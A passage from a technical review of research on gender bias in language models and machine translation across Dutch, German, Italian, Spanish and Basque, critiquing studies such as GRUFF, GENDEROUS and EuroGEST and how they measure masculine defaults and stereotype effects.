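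Using the older classes from reference grammars, which list *deur* ("door") as feminine and *muur* ("wall") as masculine, would not solve the problem. Both words take the same articles and adjective forms, so the main remaining evidence of their class is whether writers refer to them as *zij* ("she") or *hij* ("he"). These pronouns also indicate whether a person is a woman or a man, so a direction learned from them would mix the two kinds of gender the method is supposed to separate.

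Borrowing a direction from Spanish through a multilingual model is also risky. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) found that gender representations in such models are partly shared across languages and partly specific to each. A gender classifier trained in one language worked well in others, but a method trained in one language to remove gender information did not transfer easily. Xiao and Li have not tested their method on languages with common and neuter nouns.

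Nouns for things therefore cannot reveal a separate grammatical part of the single gender direction that Klein and colleagues used for Dutch. Invented pairs such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice* are a more promising way to isolate the ending in Dutch job titles.

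## How models respond when the prompt states the gender

In the Dutch BERT model, the internal position of *directeur* hardly moved when the subject changed from a man to a woman, but this doesn't show what the model would output. Other researchers state a person's gender in the prompt and then look at what the model writes or which word it gives the highest probability. Their results depend heavily on how the prompt states the gender, and a job title marked for gender is such a strong cue that it can hide a stereotype.

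### Pronouns after German job titles

Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam built *GRUFF* to test whether a model keeps using the pronoun a German text has already used for someone. In one example, a vet needed coffee because she had got up very early. The next sentence begins *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass …* ("The vet said that …"), and the missing pronoun should be *sie* ("she"). *GRUFF* uses 60 occupations translated from an English predecessor, *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), with four forms of each title.

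| Noun system | "The vet" | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| masculine | der Tierarzt | er |
| feminine | die Tierärztin | sie |
| De-e (gender-neutral) | de Tierarzte | en |
| asterisk (gender-neutral) | dier Tierarzt\*in | xier |

The last two pronouns are neopronouns, which German speakers coined for people who are neither men nor women. The test covers all four German cases, so the missing pronoun may also be *ihn* ("him") or *ihr* ("to her"). Mewes and colleagues put each of the four pronouns in the gap and counted as the model's answer the one that gave the text the highest average probability per word piece. Three German speakers answered a sample of 600 items without error.

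Of the seven models, four were masked (GBERT-base, GBERT-large, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa-base) and three were left-to-right (SauerkrautLM 8B and 70B, which are German adaptations of Llama 3, and Llama 3.3 70B). The left-to-right models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests.

When prompts such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass …* had no introductory sentence, the models almost always chose *er* after masculine titles and *sie* after feminine ones. They almost never chose a neopronoun unless an introductory sentence had already used it.

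Accuracy dropped sharply when a sentence about someone else came in between, such as one about a pet owner who had just eaten a large meal. Averaged over texts with zero to five such distractors, accuracy was 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. Since the models were nearly perfect on *er* and *sie* without distractors, these figures imply average accuracies of only about 60% and 56% with one to five distractors.

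The drop in accuracy is surprising because *Die Tierärztin* still appears just before the gap. The models can answer correctly from the job title alone, but they get many items wrong when the prompt includes more text. Most of their errors repeat the other person's pronoun, whereas only a third would if the models chose at random among the three wrong pronouns.

| Model | Errors repeating the other person's pronoun, one distractor | Five distractors |
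|---|---|---|
| GBERT-base | 86% | 83% |
| GBERT-large | 86% | 79% |
| multilingual BERT | 86% | 82% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 81% | 84% |
| SauerkrautLM 8B | 57% | 70% |
| SauerkrautLM 70B | 75% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 84% |

English models have the same weakness. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34% in the English test, where people make almost no errors. The German result may not apply to ordinary texts, though, because when the right answer is *er* or *sie*, two thirds of the possible distractors use a neopronoun. The published averages don't show how well the models do when the text mentions only a woman and a man.

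### Does more marking mean less stereotyping?

Mewes and colleagues conclude that German's more explicit gender marking results in less stereotyping than in English. Their first reason is that the scores for *er* and *sie* don't differ significantly, whereas English models do better with *he* than with *she*. Their second is that the errors form no stable pattern by occupation. A model's ranking of occupations in one grammatical case hardly predicts its ranking in another, and the rankings of different models agree mainly when the models are closely related, such as GBERT-base and GBERT-large.

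The first reason concerns a general preference for men, not stereotypes about jobs. A model could do equally well on *er* and *sie* overall and still make most of its *sie* errors with female engineers. The 3.3-point difference is also in the same direction as in English, and a non-significant result from seven models is weak evidence that there is no difference.

A problem in the design weakens the second reason. Each occupation has only one test sentence per case, so its results in two cases come from two different sentences. If the wording of one sentence favours a pronoun, that will look like a bias about the occupation in that case and disappear in the next. Different models get the same sentences, which may be why the rankings agree somewhat better between models than between cases.

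Some errors suggest that the wording of the sentence matters. In the accusative, the models used *ihn* ("him") too often for hairdressers, planners and chefs, and *sie* ("her") too often for counsellors, cashiers and stockbrokers. The errors for chefs and cashiers fit the usual stereotypes, but those for hairdressers and stockbrokers contradict them. Accusative *sie* also means "them", so a model might choose it in the stockbroker's sentence because it could refer to several clients. Moving the job titles between sentences would show whether the job or the wording causes the errors.

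A more basic problem is that the title always agrees with the pronoun. No item describes a woman with an unmarked title, so the ending can mask a stereotype here, as it could in BEC-Pro's German half. The near-perfect scores therefore show that gender marking can keep a stereotype from affecting the answer, but they don't show that the model's stereotype is weaker.

German grammar makes the missing items hard to write, but Dutch allows them. A text could begin *De directeur had koffie nodig, omdat zij vroeg was opgestaan* ("The director needed coffee because she had got up early") and continue *De directeur zei dat …* ("The director said that …"). A second version would replace *directeur* with *directrice*. The difference in accuracy between the two versions would show how much the feminine ending helps, and comparing accuracy across jobs with unmarked titles would show how much stereotypes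 interfere.

Experiments without gender-marked titles suggest that models' accuracy depends on how clearly other cues show the gender. In English text, *ProText* (2026) found that models misgendered people less than 5% of the time when pronouns stated the gender, but often when nothing did. Models can therefore do well without marked nouns, at least when the pronoun is clear.

A speaker's voice is a much weaker cue. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had synthetic male and female voices read passages about stereotypically male, neutral or female topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin. The Spanish passages contained no adjectives or participles that would show the speaker's gender. They then asked five speech models (GPT-4o-audio, Gemini 2.5 native audio, GLM-4-Voice-9B, Step-Audio-2-mini and Kimi-Audio-7B) for the speaker's gender in one word. All five relied on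 the topic as well as the voice. Each step, from a male to a neutral topic or from a neutral to a female one, multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. The worst model misidentified the gender of 90% of speakers whose topic clashed with their voice, and 2% of those whose topic matched it.

In the speech experiment, the words don't indicate the person's gender, whereas the titles in *GRUFF* mark the same gender as the pronoun. But hearing a voice is a different task from reading a pronoun, so the result doesn't predict how often a text model would call a female *directeur* "he".

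### "Men" and "women" after a German plural

*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) adapts a French reading experiment to test language models in German. One sentence introduces a group, as in *Die Tierärztinnen warteten auf den Stufen* ("The vets were waiting on the steps"). In the next, some men, women or people are in a good mood, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to *Männer*, *Frauen* and a neutral word.

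The study used ten German titles, each in eight forms. These included the masculine, the feminine, double forms such as *Tierärztinnen und Tierärzte*, and spellings meant to include everyone, such as *Tierärzt\*innen*. Combining these forms with 44 pairs of sentences and three continuations made 10,560 items. The only German model was EM LeoLM Mistral 7B.

*Männer* was the most probable word after every form, including the feminine one. The choice among the three continuations accounted for 33% of the variation in log probability, while the match between the title and the continuation accounted for 5%. In English, with the larger model Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 3% and 19%. But "men" was still about three times as probable as "women" in English after a neutral plural.

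Bartl, Murphy and Leavy conclude that the German model's male bias overrides the gender stated in the prompt. But they compare raw probabilities, whereas BEC-Pro corrected for each word's prior probability. In an invented example, *Männer* has a probability of 4% after the masculine title and 2% after the feminine one, while *Frauen* rises from 0.2% to 1%. *Männer* is more probable both times, but the ratio falls from twenty to two, so the ending has considerably affected the model's predictions. The real results moved in the same direction, since *Frauen* had its highest probability after feminine titles.

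The translation also introduces an ambiguity. The English example has "some of the men", which refers back to the group, but the German one has *einige Männer* ("some men"), which can introduce new people. After a sentence about female vets, a writer would hardly refer to some of them as *einige Frauen*, but could naturally use *einige Männer* to introduce other people. Using *einige der Männer* and *einige der Frauen* would remove the ambiguity.

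When the same German model wrote its own continuations, the male bias was much weaker. In a pilot with 160 items, 100 continuations referred back to the group. All those that mentioned women followed a feminine title, and most that mentioned men followed a masculine one. The pilot had only 20 items with feminine titles and one annotator. The model also often just repeated the title, such as *Tierärztinnen* (female vets), which is correct but doesn't require understanding the group's gender.

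### Free completions in Italian and English

In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had nine models complete sentences about people at work. Italian marks gender much as Spanish does, so most of the Italian prompts show it in the job title, as in *avvocato* and *avvocata* ("lawyer"). The neutral Italian prompts use an existing neutral expression or a spelling such as *avvocat\**. The English prompts rely on pronouns, as in "she is a nurse and she aspires to". Two annotators labelled 4,500 completions, or about 83 for each combination of model, language and gender.

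In English, the models misgendered hardly any women and about 2% of the people referred to with neutral *they*. In Italian, they misgendered 9% of the people with feminine titles and 25% of those with neutral titles. They never misgendered a man in either language, and about 90% of the Italian errors treated the person as a man. The study's main text reports misgendering in 36.6% of Italian completions, but the detailed results imply about 11%.

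| Model | Feminine titles, Italian | Neutral titles, Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 9% | 41% |
| Gemma 7B | 7% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 25% | 50% |

Instruction tuning raised the error rate for neutral titles in all four pairs of models, and for feminine titles in three. Each rate comes from about 83 completions, so a rate of 25% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The rise for Mistral is clear, but the one for Llama 3.1 70B could be chance. Casula and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on English when they train models to avoid bias, and that this has side effects in other languages.

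Results look much worse in Italian than in English here, but the prompts also differ in how they state the gender. The English prompt "She is a nurse and she aspires to" repeats the pronoun shortly before the model starts writing, while an Italian prompt may state the gender only through the title and a few word endings.

Some of the errors may also be in the form of a word rather than the gender of the person. Casula and colleagues count "she aspires to be a foreman" as misgendering because the feminine word is *forewoman*, though the sentence still refers to the woman as "she". An Italian completion that describes an *avvocata* with a masculine noun could likewise still be about a woman. Labelling the two kinds of error separately would show how often the models got the person's gender wrong.

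In Italian, the models also sometimes treated feminine titles as something other than a person. They treated 12.3% of feminine titles as something abstract (compared with 1.9% of masculine titles), 6.7% as an object (3.3%) and 8.9% as the profession as a whole (2.8%). Some feminine titles are rare, and Italian uses some of the same endings for machines, as in *lavatrice* ("washing machine"). In three models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B Instruct), *macchina* ("machine") was among the ten words most typical of completions after feminine titles. Because a feminine ending doesn't always indicate a woman, a test in Italian should exclude titles that could also name a device.

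Even when the models got the gender right, they described women and men somewhat differently. In English, nearly all of them used more communal words for women, such as *reliable* and *honest*, than words about ambition and competence. Comments on physical appearance were rare and mostly about women. Averaged over the model-by-model results, they appeared in 2.4% of completions about women and 0.7% of those about men, though the summary table gives 4% for women. Private life came up about equally often, in 23% of completions about women and 21% of those about men. *Mother* was among the most typical words for women in the base versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but dropped out of the top ten after instruction tuning.

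The word lists are harder to interpret in Italian. The typical words after feminine titles include *antiche* ("ancient") and *utilizzate* ("used"), which are feminine plurals. Even if a model described male and female lawyers identically, the adjectives would have different endings and would be counted as different words. The same problem affects another analysis, in which Casula and colleagues turned completions into lists of numbers and grouped similar ones. Completions about the same job were slightly more alike when the gender was the same (an effect size of about 0.55, against 0.50 across genders), but grammatical agreement alone might produce that gap. Reducing each word to its dictionary form before the comparison would remove most of these grammatical differences.

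### Recommending and matching jobs

Job recommendations avoid part of this problem, because a researcher can ignore the job title's ending and look only at the kind of work. Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, asked models to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. They varied the friend's pronoun and country of origin, then sorted the suggestions into 22 categories. *Limpiador* and *limpiadora* ("cleaner") fall into the same category, so the difference in ending doesn't count as bias.

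Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues tested five models in English (Llama 2 7B, Alpaca 7B, Latxa 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct), but only the two Llama 3 models in Spanish and German. Spanish prompts gave the most balanced recommendations across genders and countries. Llama 3 8B Instruct was more balanced than Llama 3 8B in all three languages. They measured balance by comparing the recommendations with a perfectly even distribution, which they acknowledge is only one possible idea of fairness.

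Mewes and colleagues cite the Spanish result to support their claim about gender marking. However, the friend in these prompts has no job title, so the experiment doesn't test whether a marked title reduces stereotyping. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues instead suggest that a model trained on Spanish may give less weight to *él* ("he") and *ella* ("she") because Spanish speakers usually leave out subject pronouns.

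The wording of the prompts could matter just as much. The Spanish example calls the friend *una persona conocida* who *ha sido despedida* ("an acquaintance who has been laid off"). *Conocida* and *despedida* are feminine because they agree with *persona*, even if the friend is a man, so they may blur the difference between *él* ("he") and *ella* ("she"). The German example has no such noun and uses *er* ("he") several times. Spanish may therefore look less biased partly because its prompts state the gender less clearly.

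A fair job search system should ignore the gender of a job title. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) compares the rankings of matching jobs produced by the masculine and feminine forms of the same title. It covers German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and tests five models that turn text into lists of numbers: two versions each of Multilingual E5 and the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, and a multilingual MiniLM.

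Their score is the average share of jobs that the two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on down the whole list. Identical rankings score 1, and long lists in unrelated orders score about 0.5. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.67. With a list of masculine titles to search, the models scored between 0.89 and 0.93 in German and between 0.91 and 0.94 in Spanish, so the ending changed the rankings in both languages, but not drastically.

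For the base version of Multilingual E5, the Spanish pair with the lowest score was *abogado* and *abogada*. The top 20 results for the masculine query included 2 for assistants or associates, while those for the feminine query included 8 for assistants, associates or interns. If an employer used such a system, a woman who entered *abogada* could see more junior jobs than a man who entered *abogado*. This result comes closer to showing allocational harm than most research on languages other than English, but it is the most extreme of 81 Spanish pairs and involves no real applicants.

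The cause could be a stereotype about female lawyers or simply spelling. *Abogado* shares a whole word with *abogado penalista* ("criminal lawyer"), while *abogada* doesn't, so titles such as *asistente* ("assistant"), which have one form for everyone, may rank higher for the feminine query. If spelling is the cause, the masculine query should do worse in a list of feminine titles. If a stereotype is the cause, *abogada* should still be matched with junior jobs in both lists. The harm to the applicant is the same either way, and a system could fix both problems by converting the query and all titles to one form before searching.

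### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that were already old in 2026. The newest model in *GRUFF* is Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and *Job Unfair* tests no newer models. There seems to be no published test of whether models released in 2026 keep to a stated gender in German, Dutch or Spanish.

The nearest evidence is a side check in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' factual errors. Some of its German prompts introduced the user as a professor, using either the masculine or the feminine form of the word. The form made little or no difference to how often the models, which included Qwen 3.5 27B, used phrases such as praise. This is a reassuring sign of equal treatment, but the check didn't measure whether a model would later refer to the *Professorin* as "she".

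## What models do when they must choose the gendered form

The English sentence "The nurse finished the work" does not specify the nurse's gender, but a Spanish translator normally has to choose between *el enfermero* and *la enfermera*. Translating from Basque raises the same problem because Basque has no grammatical gender and uses the same pronouns for women and men. In these translation tests, the gender marking is in the model's output, so word endings in the prompt cannot reveal the answer, whereas they did in *GRUFF* and the German half of BEC-Pro.

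The two options can differ in more than their endings. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) lists the German words *Krankenpfleger* and *Krankenschwester* for "nurse", and *Kinderbetreuer* and *Kindermädchen* for "nanny". *Kindermädchen* is grammatically neuter, so a program that infers a person's gender from the noun's grammatical gender would miss that the word means a woman. A few job titles, such as the German *Reinigungskraft* ("cleaner"), use the same noun for any gender.

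When the source text doesn't specify a nurse's gender, either *el enfermero* or *la enfermera* is correct. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos et al., 2025) therefore looks for bias in patterns across many translations, such as rendering every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man.

### Masculine default and stereotype effect

Two different patterns can produce many masculine translations. A masculine default is a preference for masculine forms whatever the job. A stereotype effect is a difference between jobs. Suppose that system A uses feminine forms for 10% of people in male-majority jobs and 40% of people in female-majority jobs. The 30-point difference is a stereotype effect, and the masculine majority even in female-majority jobs points to a default. Two more invented systems show why a test needs both numbers:

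| System | Feminine forms, male-majority jobs | Feminine forms, female-majority jobs | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% | 30 points |
| B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| C | 35% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |

If a study reports only the average, readers can't distinguish A from B, even though B has no stereotype effect. They also can't distinguish A from C, which has no masculine default, if the study reports only the difference. The average is a fair measure of the default only if the two groups of jobs are about equally lopsided, and balanced jobs give a more direct measure.

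*ConGA* (2026) provides guidelines for marking gender in translations, which a linguist applied to Italian translations of English sentences. Where the English left a person's gender open and the Italian showed one, TowerLLM chose the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times. For mBART, the figures were 221 and 29. Both systems clearly favored masculine forms, but without a breakdown by job, these totals could reflect any mixture of the two effects.

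Whether a stereotype effect counts as bias depends on what it is compared with. In *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, Biesialska, Solans and colleagues distinguish between how far a model is from neutrality and how far it is from the real workforce. If women held 20% of the jobs in one group and 80% in the other, a neutral system would show no difference between the groups, and a system that mirrored the workforce would show a difference of 60 points. System A's 30-point difference would be too large for neutrality but too small to match the workforce.

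A model's choice of gender can also be compared with a third standard, people's beliefs. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences, whose pronouns are gender-neutral, into English. Google Translate's choice of "he" or "she" was closer to Hungarians' perceptions of the jobs than to employment statistics.

### From English into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch

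Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, translated sentences such as "The assistant finished the work" with DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B. They chose 30 jobs from US statistics, ten held mostly by women, ten mostly by men and ten by both, and combined each with 15 adjectives. Including the 30 sentences without an adjective, this made 480 sentences. They labelled the gender of every translation by hand.

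Averaged over the four systems, 73.5% of the Spanish translations were masculine, 72.3% of the Greek and 67.3% of the German. GPT-4o used masculine forms most often in these languages (76.7%) and EuroLLM least often (65.7%), though EuroLLM's figure is low partly because it made more errors.

The breakdown by job shows both a masculine default and an effect of stereotype. The systems translated male-majority and balanced jobs as masculine 87% to 93% of the time, and most of the rest were errors. A stereotype can't explain that result for balanced jobs, so it is good evidence of a masculine default. Nearly all the feminine forms went to the ten female-majority jobs. In German, 17% of all translations were feminine, which implies that about half of the translations for those ten jobs were. The systems may also have associated male-majority jobs with men more strongly than balanced ones, but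 the test couldn't detect this because there were almost no feminine forms in either group.

Adjectives affected the choice of gender only where there was room for variation. Among the female-majority jobs, "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. So did "stable", a stereotypically masculine adjective, probably because the systems often took it to mean a stable for horses.

Dutch was the exception, with between 60% (EuroLLM) and 75% (GPT-4o) of translations labelled "neutral" and about 10% feminine. Hackenbuchner and colleagues labelled a title neutral if Van Dale, the main Dutch dictionary, marks it "m/v/x", meaning that it applies to men, women and others. A high share of neutral labels therefore doesn't mean that the systems treated women and men more equally in Dutch. When they asked GPT-4o to label the same translations, it labelled most of them male. Agreement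 between its labels and theirs was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for Spanish.

### Should an unmarked Dutch title count as male?

Dutch speakers use most unmarked job titles for women as well as men, and many of these titles have no feminine form. Others have a feminine form with a different meaning. Hackenbuchner and colleagues point out that most people understand *boerin*, the feminine of *boer* ("farmer"), as a farmer's wife. Counting every unmarked title as male would make these features of Dutch look like bias in the system.

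Icelandic speakers generally use masculine job titles for everyone, and only some titles have a feminine counterpart. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines a test that nevertheless required two Icelandic versions of each sentence, differing only in gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the translations, made up a feminine word for "writer". For a nuclear plant operator, it used the same invented word in both versions and added "(fem.)" to one.

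A translation can still mark a person as male when the job title is neutral. Hackenbuchner and colleagues also tested 30 sentences with "their", such as "The hairdresser finished their work". In Dutch, the systems often translated "their" as *zijn* ("his"), as in *De kapper is klaar met zijn werk*. The share of Dutch translations labelled male was 70% for DeepL, 73% for Google Translate and 63% for EuroLLM, while the share labelled female ranged from 0% to 20%. GPT-4o did much better, with 70% labelled neutral and 23% male.

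The pronoun is better evidence than the title, but it is not conclusive, because Dutch writers have traditionally also used *zijn* for a person of unknown gender. A Dutch test should therefore record the form of the title and the pronoun separately. It should also give exclusively male words such as *verpleger* their own label, and calculate the share of feminine titles only for jobs where speakers use both forms.

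### From Basque into Spanish and French

The 2026 Basque benchmarks include more recent systems. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT, a well-known English test, into 1,827 Basque sentences with 78 job titles. Fifteen systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and fourteen of those systems also translated them into French. The researchers compared the share of feminine forms for each job with figures from the Basque public employment service.

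| System | Correlation, Spanish | Correlation, French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.158 |

Latxa is a version of Llama adapted to Basque, and the adaptation raised the correlation at both sizes tested.

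A correlation measures whether feminine forms become more common as the share of women rises. It doesn't depend on how common those forms are overall, so a system that used them for 0% to 20% of people could have a correlation of 1. Murillo and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign that a system reflects the real workforce, but the same number measures a stereotype effect. Claude's low correlation doesn't show that it is less biased, either. A system that makes nearly everyone masculine has little variation to correlate, and Claude was among the systems that deviated most from the workforce for "housekeeper" in Spanish.

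All the systems favoured masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues measured this for each job with GRAPE, the score from *Assumed Identities*. The masculine version divides the share of masculine translations by the share of men in the job and subtracts 1. A score of 0 means the shares match, and 1 means the share of masculine translations is twice the share of men. The last two columns below follow from this definition.

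| Job | Women in the workforce | Masculine score, Spanish | Highest possible score | Implied masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
| tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
| receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 6.6 | over 100% |
| hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

"Housekeeper" has by far the highest score but the lowest implied share of masculine translations. Its score is so high because it is divided by the share of housekeepers who are men, which is only 3.5%. The score for "cashier" is higher than the definition allows, so at least one figure in that row must be wrong.

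The Spanish result for housekeepers may also include feminine translations counted as masculine. The usual word for a female housekeeper is *ama de llaves*, which takes *el* because Spanish uses *el* instead of *la* directly before a feminine noun that begins with a stressed *a*. Murillo and colleagues determined a title's gender from its article, and looked at the ending only if the article wasn't enough, so their method could have misclassified *el ama de llaves*. French has no such rule, and its score for housekeepers is similar (24.6), which suggests that the masculine preference is real. Still, someone should check the Spanish translations by hand.

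"Nurse" was the only job that several systems consistently translated in the feminine. Its feminine score was 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French. Murillo and colleagues call these scores very weak compared with the masculine ones, but feminine scores for female-majority jobs can't be large. If 80% of nurses were women, the maximum would be 0.25, and a score of 0.18 would mean feminine forms in 94% of translations. The systems seem to have treated nurses and hairdressers in opposite ways, although most workers in both jobs are women. A stereotype specific to nursing fits this better than knowledge of the workforce does.

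The newest systems in these translation studies date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the models in use at the end of 2026.

### When the sentence states the gender

A masculine default is easier to defend when the source leaves the gender open than when it uses "she". In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) translated pairs of WinoMT sentences into Italian. One pair consists of "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he" in place of "she". This pair counts as correct only if the librarian is *la bibliotecaria* in the first translation and *il bibliotecario* in the second. They call the share of correct pairs minimal pair accuracy.

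They tested three dedicated translation models. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) added three text-generating models: Llama 2; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 trained further on translation data and other text; and TowerInstruct, an instruction-tuned TowerBase. The middle columns show how often each model gave the title the right gender.

| Model | "He", male-typed job | "She", male-typed job | "He", female-typed job | "She", female-typed job | Correct pairs |
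|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77% | 9% | 59% | 34% | 6% |
| NLLB-200 | 87% | 24% | 70% | 63% | 30% |
| mBART | 92% | 36% | 72% | 61% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 10% | 70% | 40% | 13% |
| TowerBase | 89% | 8% | 65% | 42% | 12% |
| TowerInstruct | 87% | 41% | 58% | 65% | 37% |

Both effects appear again. After "she", mBART's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher for female-typed jobs than for male-typed ones, which is a stereotype effect. But mBART was also right for 72% of men in female-typed jobs and only 36% of women in male-typed ones. Stereotypes alone don't explain that gap, because they should make the two groups about equally hard to translate. None of the three dedicated models ever produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

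The 2025 paper concludes that the models ignore gender cues in most cases. That is too strong for mBART. For male-typed jobs, it used a masculine form 92% of the time with "he", so at most 8% of forms were feminine, compared with 36% with "she". The pronoun therefore raised the feminine share by at least 28 points. OPUS-MT shows no comparable effect. However, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), OPUS-MT models for other languages responded somewhat to gender cues. They produced only masculine words for a mechanic of unstated gender, but when the context showed that the mechanic was a woman, the Spanish, French and Ukrainian outputs included both forms.

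Minimal pair accuracy also needs a baseline. A model that always picks the same form for a job scores 0%, but one that ignores the pronoun and picks at random scores 25% on average, since it has a 50% chance of getting each sentence right. A score of 30% is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses the pronoun than it seems. Subtracting the percentage of pairs in which the model got both sentences wrong would correct for random choices.

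The 2026 study measured the masculine default directly by replacing "he" and "she" with "they". In translations with a recognisable gender, Llama 2 and TowerBase used masculine forms about 85% of the time and TowerInstruct 75%. Instruction tuning was associated with a weaker default and better use of pronouns, but also with lower accuracy for men.

Both studies examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other words when it computes the representation of one word. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the words. The sentences averaged 13 words, so equal weights would be about 0.08 each. In Llama 2, one head gave feminine pronouns a weight of 0.11 while the model was producing the job title. The weight rose to 0.17 in TowerBase, even though TowerBase had a slightly lower share of correct pairs, and to 0.19 in TowerInstruct, whose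 share was almost three times as high. More attention to "she" was evidently not enough to change the translation. The measurements come only from pairs that the models translated correctly, so they can't explain the errors in the others.

WinoMT sentences are harder than most real text because the pronoun comes after the job title and could refer to either of two people. In the *ConGA* sentences, when the English made clear that someone was a woman and the Italian showed a gender, TowerLLM used the feminine 104 times and the masculine 8 times. mBART used the feminine 88 times and the masculine 25 times.

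### Masculine and feminine versions of the same statement

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tests the choice without asking a model to translate. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a statement, in English and 29 other European languages, including Dutch, German and Spanish. The statements are about character and behaviour rather than jobs, and each belongs to one of 16 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional" or "men are leaders". In Slovak, "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* if the speaker is a man and *Som emotívna* if the speaker is a woman. Where a statement has no gendered ending, *EuroGEST* adds "he said" or "she said", or uses "the man" and "the woman".

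The score works as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word piece, and average over the sentence.
2. Subtract the feminine version's average from the masculine version's, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that the model prefers the masculine version. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would reverse the meaning.)
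3. Average the scores of all the statements that belong to one stereotype.
4. Rank the 16 stereotypes within each language from most to least masculine.

Ranking removes a masculine preference that applies equally to every statement. In this invented example, the scores in language B are all 0.15 higher than in language A:

| Stereotype | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| women are beautiful | 0.45 | 0.60 |
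| women are neat | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| men are strong | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| men are leaders | 0.65 | 0.80 |

In language B, the model prefers the masculine version even for "women are beautiful", but the order is the same in both languages, and so is the gap of 0.15 between the averages for male and female stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues also report an overall stereotype rate, the male average divided by the female one, which doesn't fully cancel the effect of the masculine default. The rate is 1.32 in language A and 1.24 in language B, so language B would appear less stereotyped only because its default is stronger.

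Averaging over the whole sentence also makes effects look small. If the masculine form of one word is three times as probable as the feminine and nothing else differs, a direct comparison of the two forms gives 0.75, but the EuroGEST score for a sentence of ten word pieces is 0.53.

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models and consistently found 13 of the 16 stereotypes. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Within a model family, larger models had higher stereotype rates, and instruction tuning did not reliably reduce them.

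One objection is that these labels equate grammatical gender with social gender. This is a serious problem for job titles, as the Icelandic case shows. It matters less for first-person statements, where the ending normally agrees with the speaker's gender. When the ending agrees with a noun instead, as in the Italian for "I am an emotional person", men and women use the same form, so the statement doesn't enter the gendered set. Writers may also use the masculine when they have no particular speaker in mind, but ranking removes this effect too, unless they do so more often for some stereotypes than others.

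The method for finding pairs lets some errors through. It accepts two translations that differ by up to two letters in one word, and in some statements about romance that word describes the partner rather than the speaker. The label is then correct only if the speaker is heterosexual. Professional translators agreed with 94.5% of the labels they checked in the gendered languages, so such errors are unlikely to produce the main pattern.

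### Workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian

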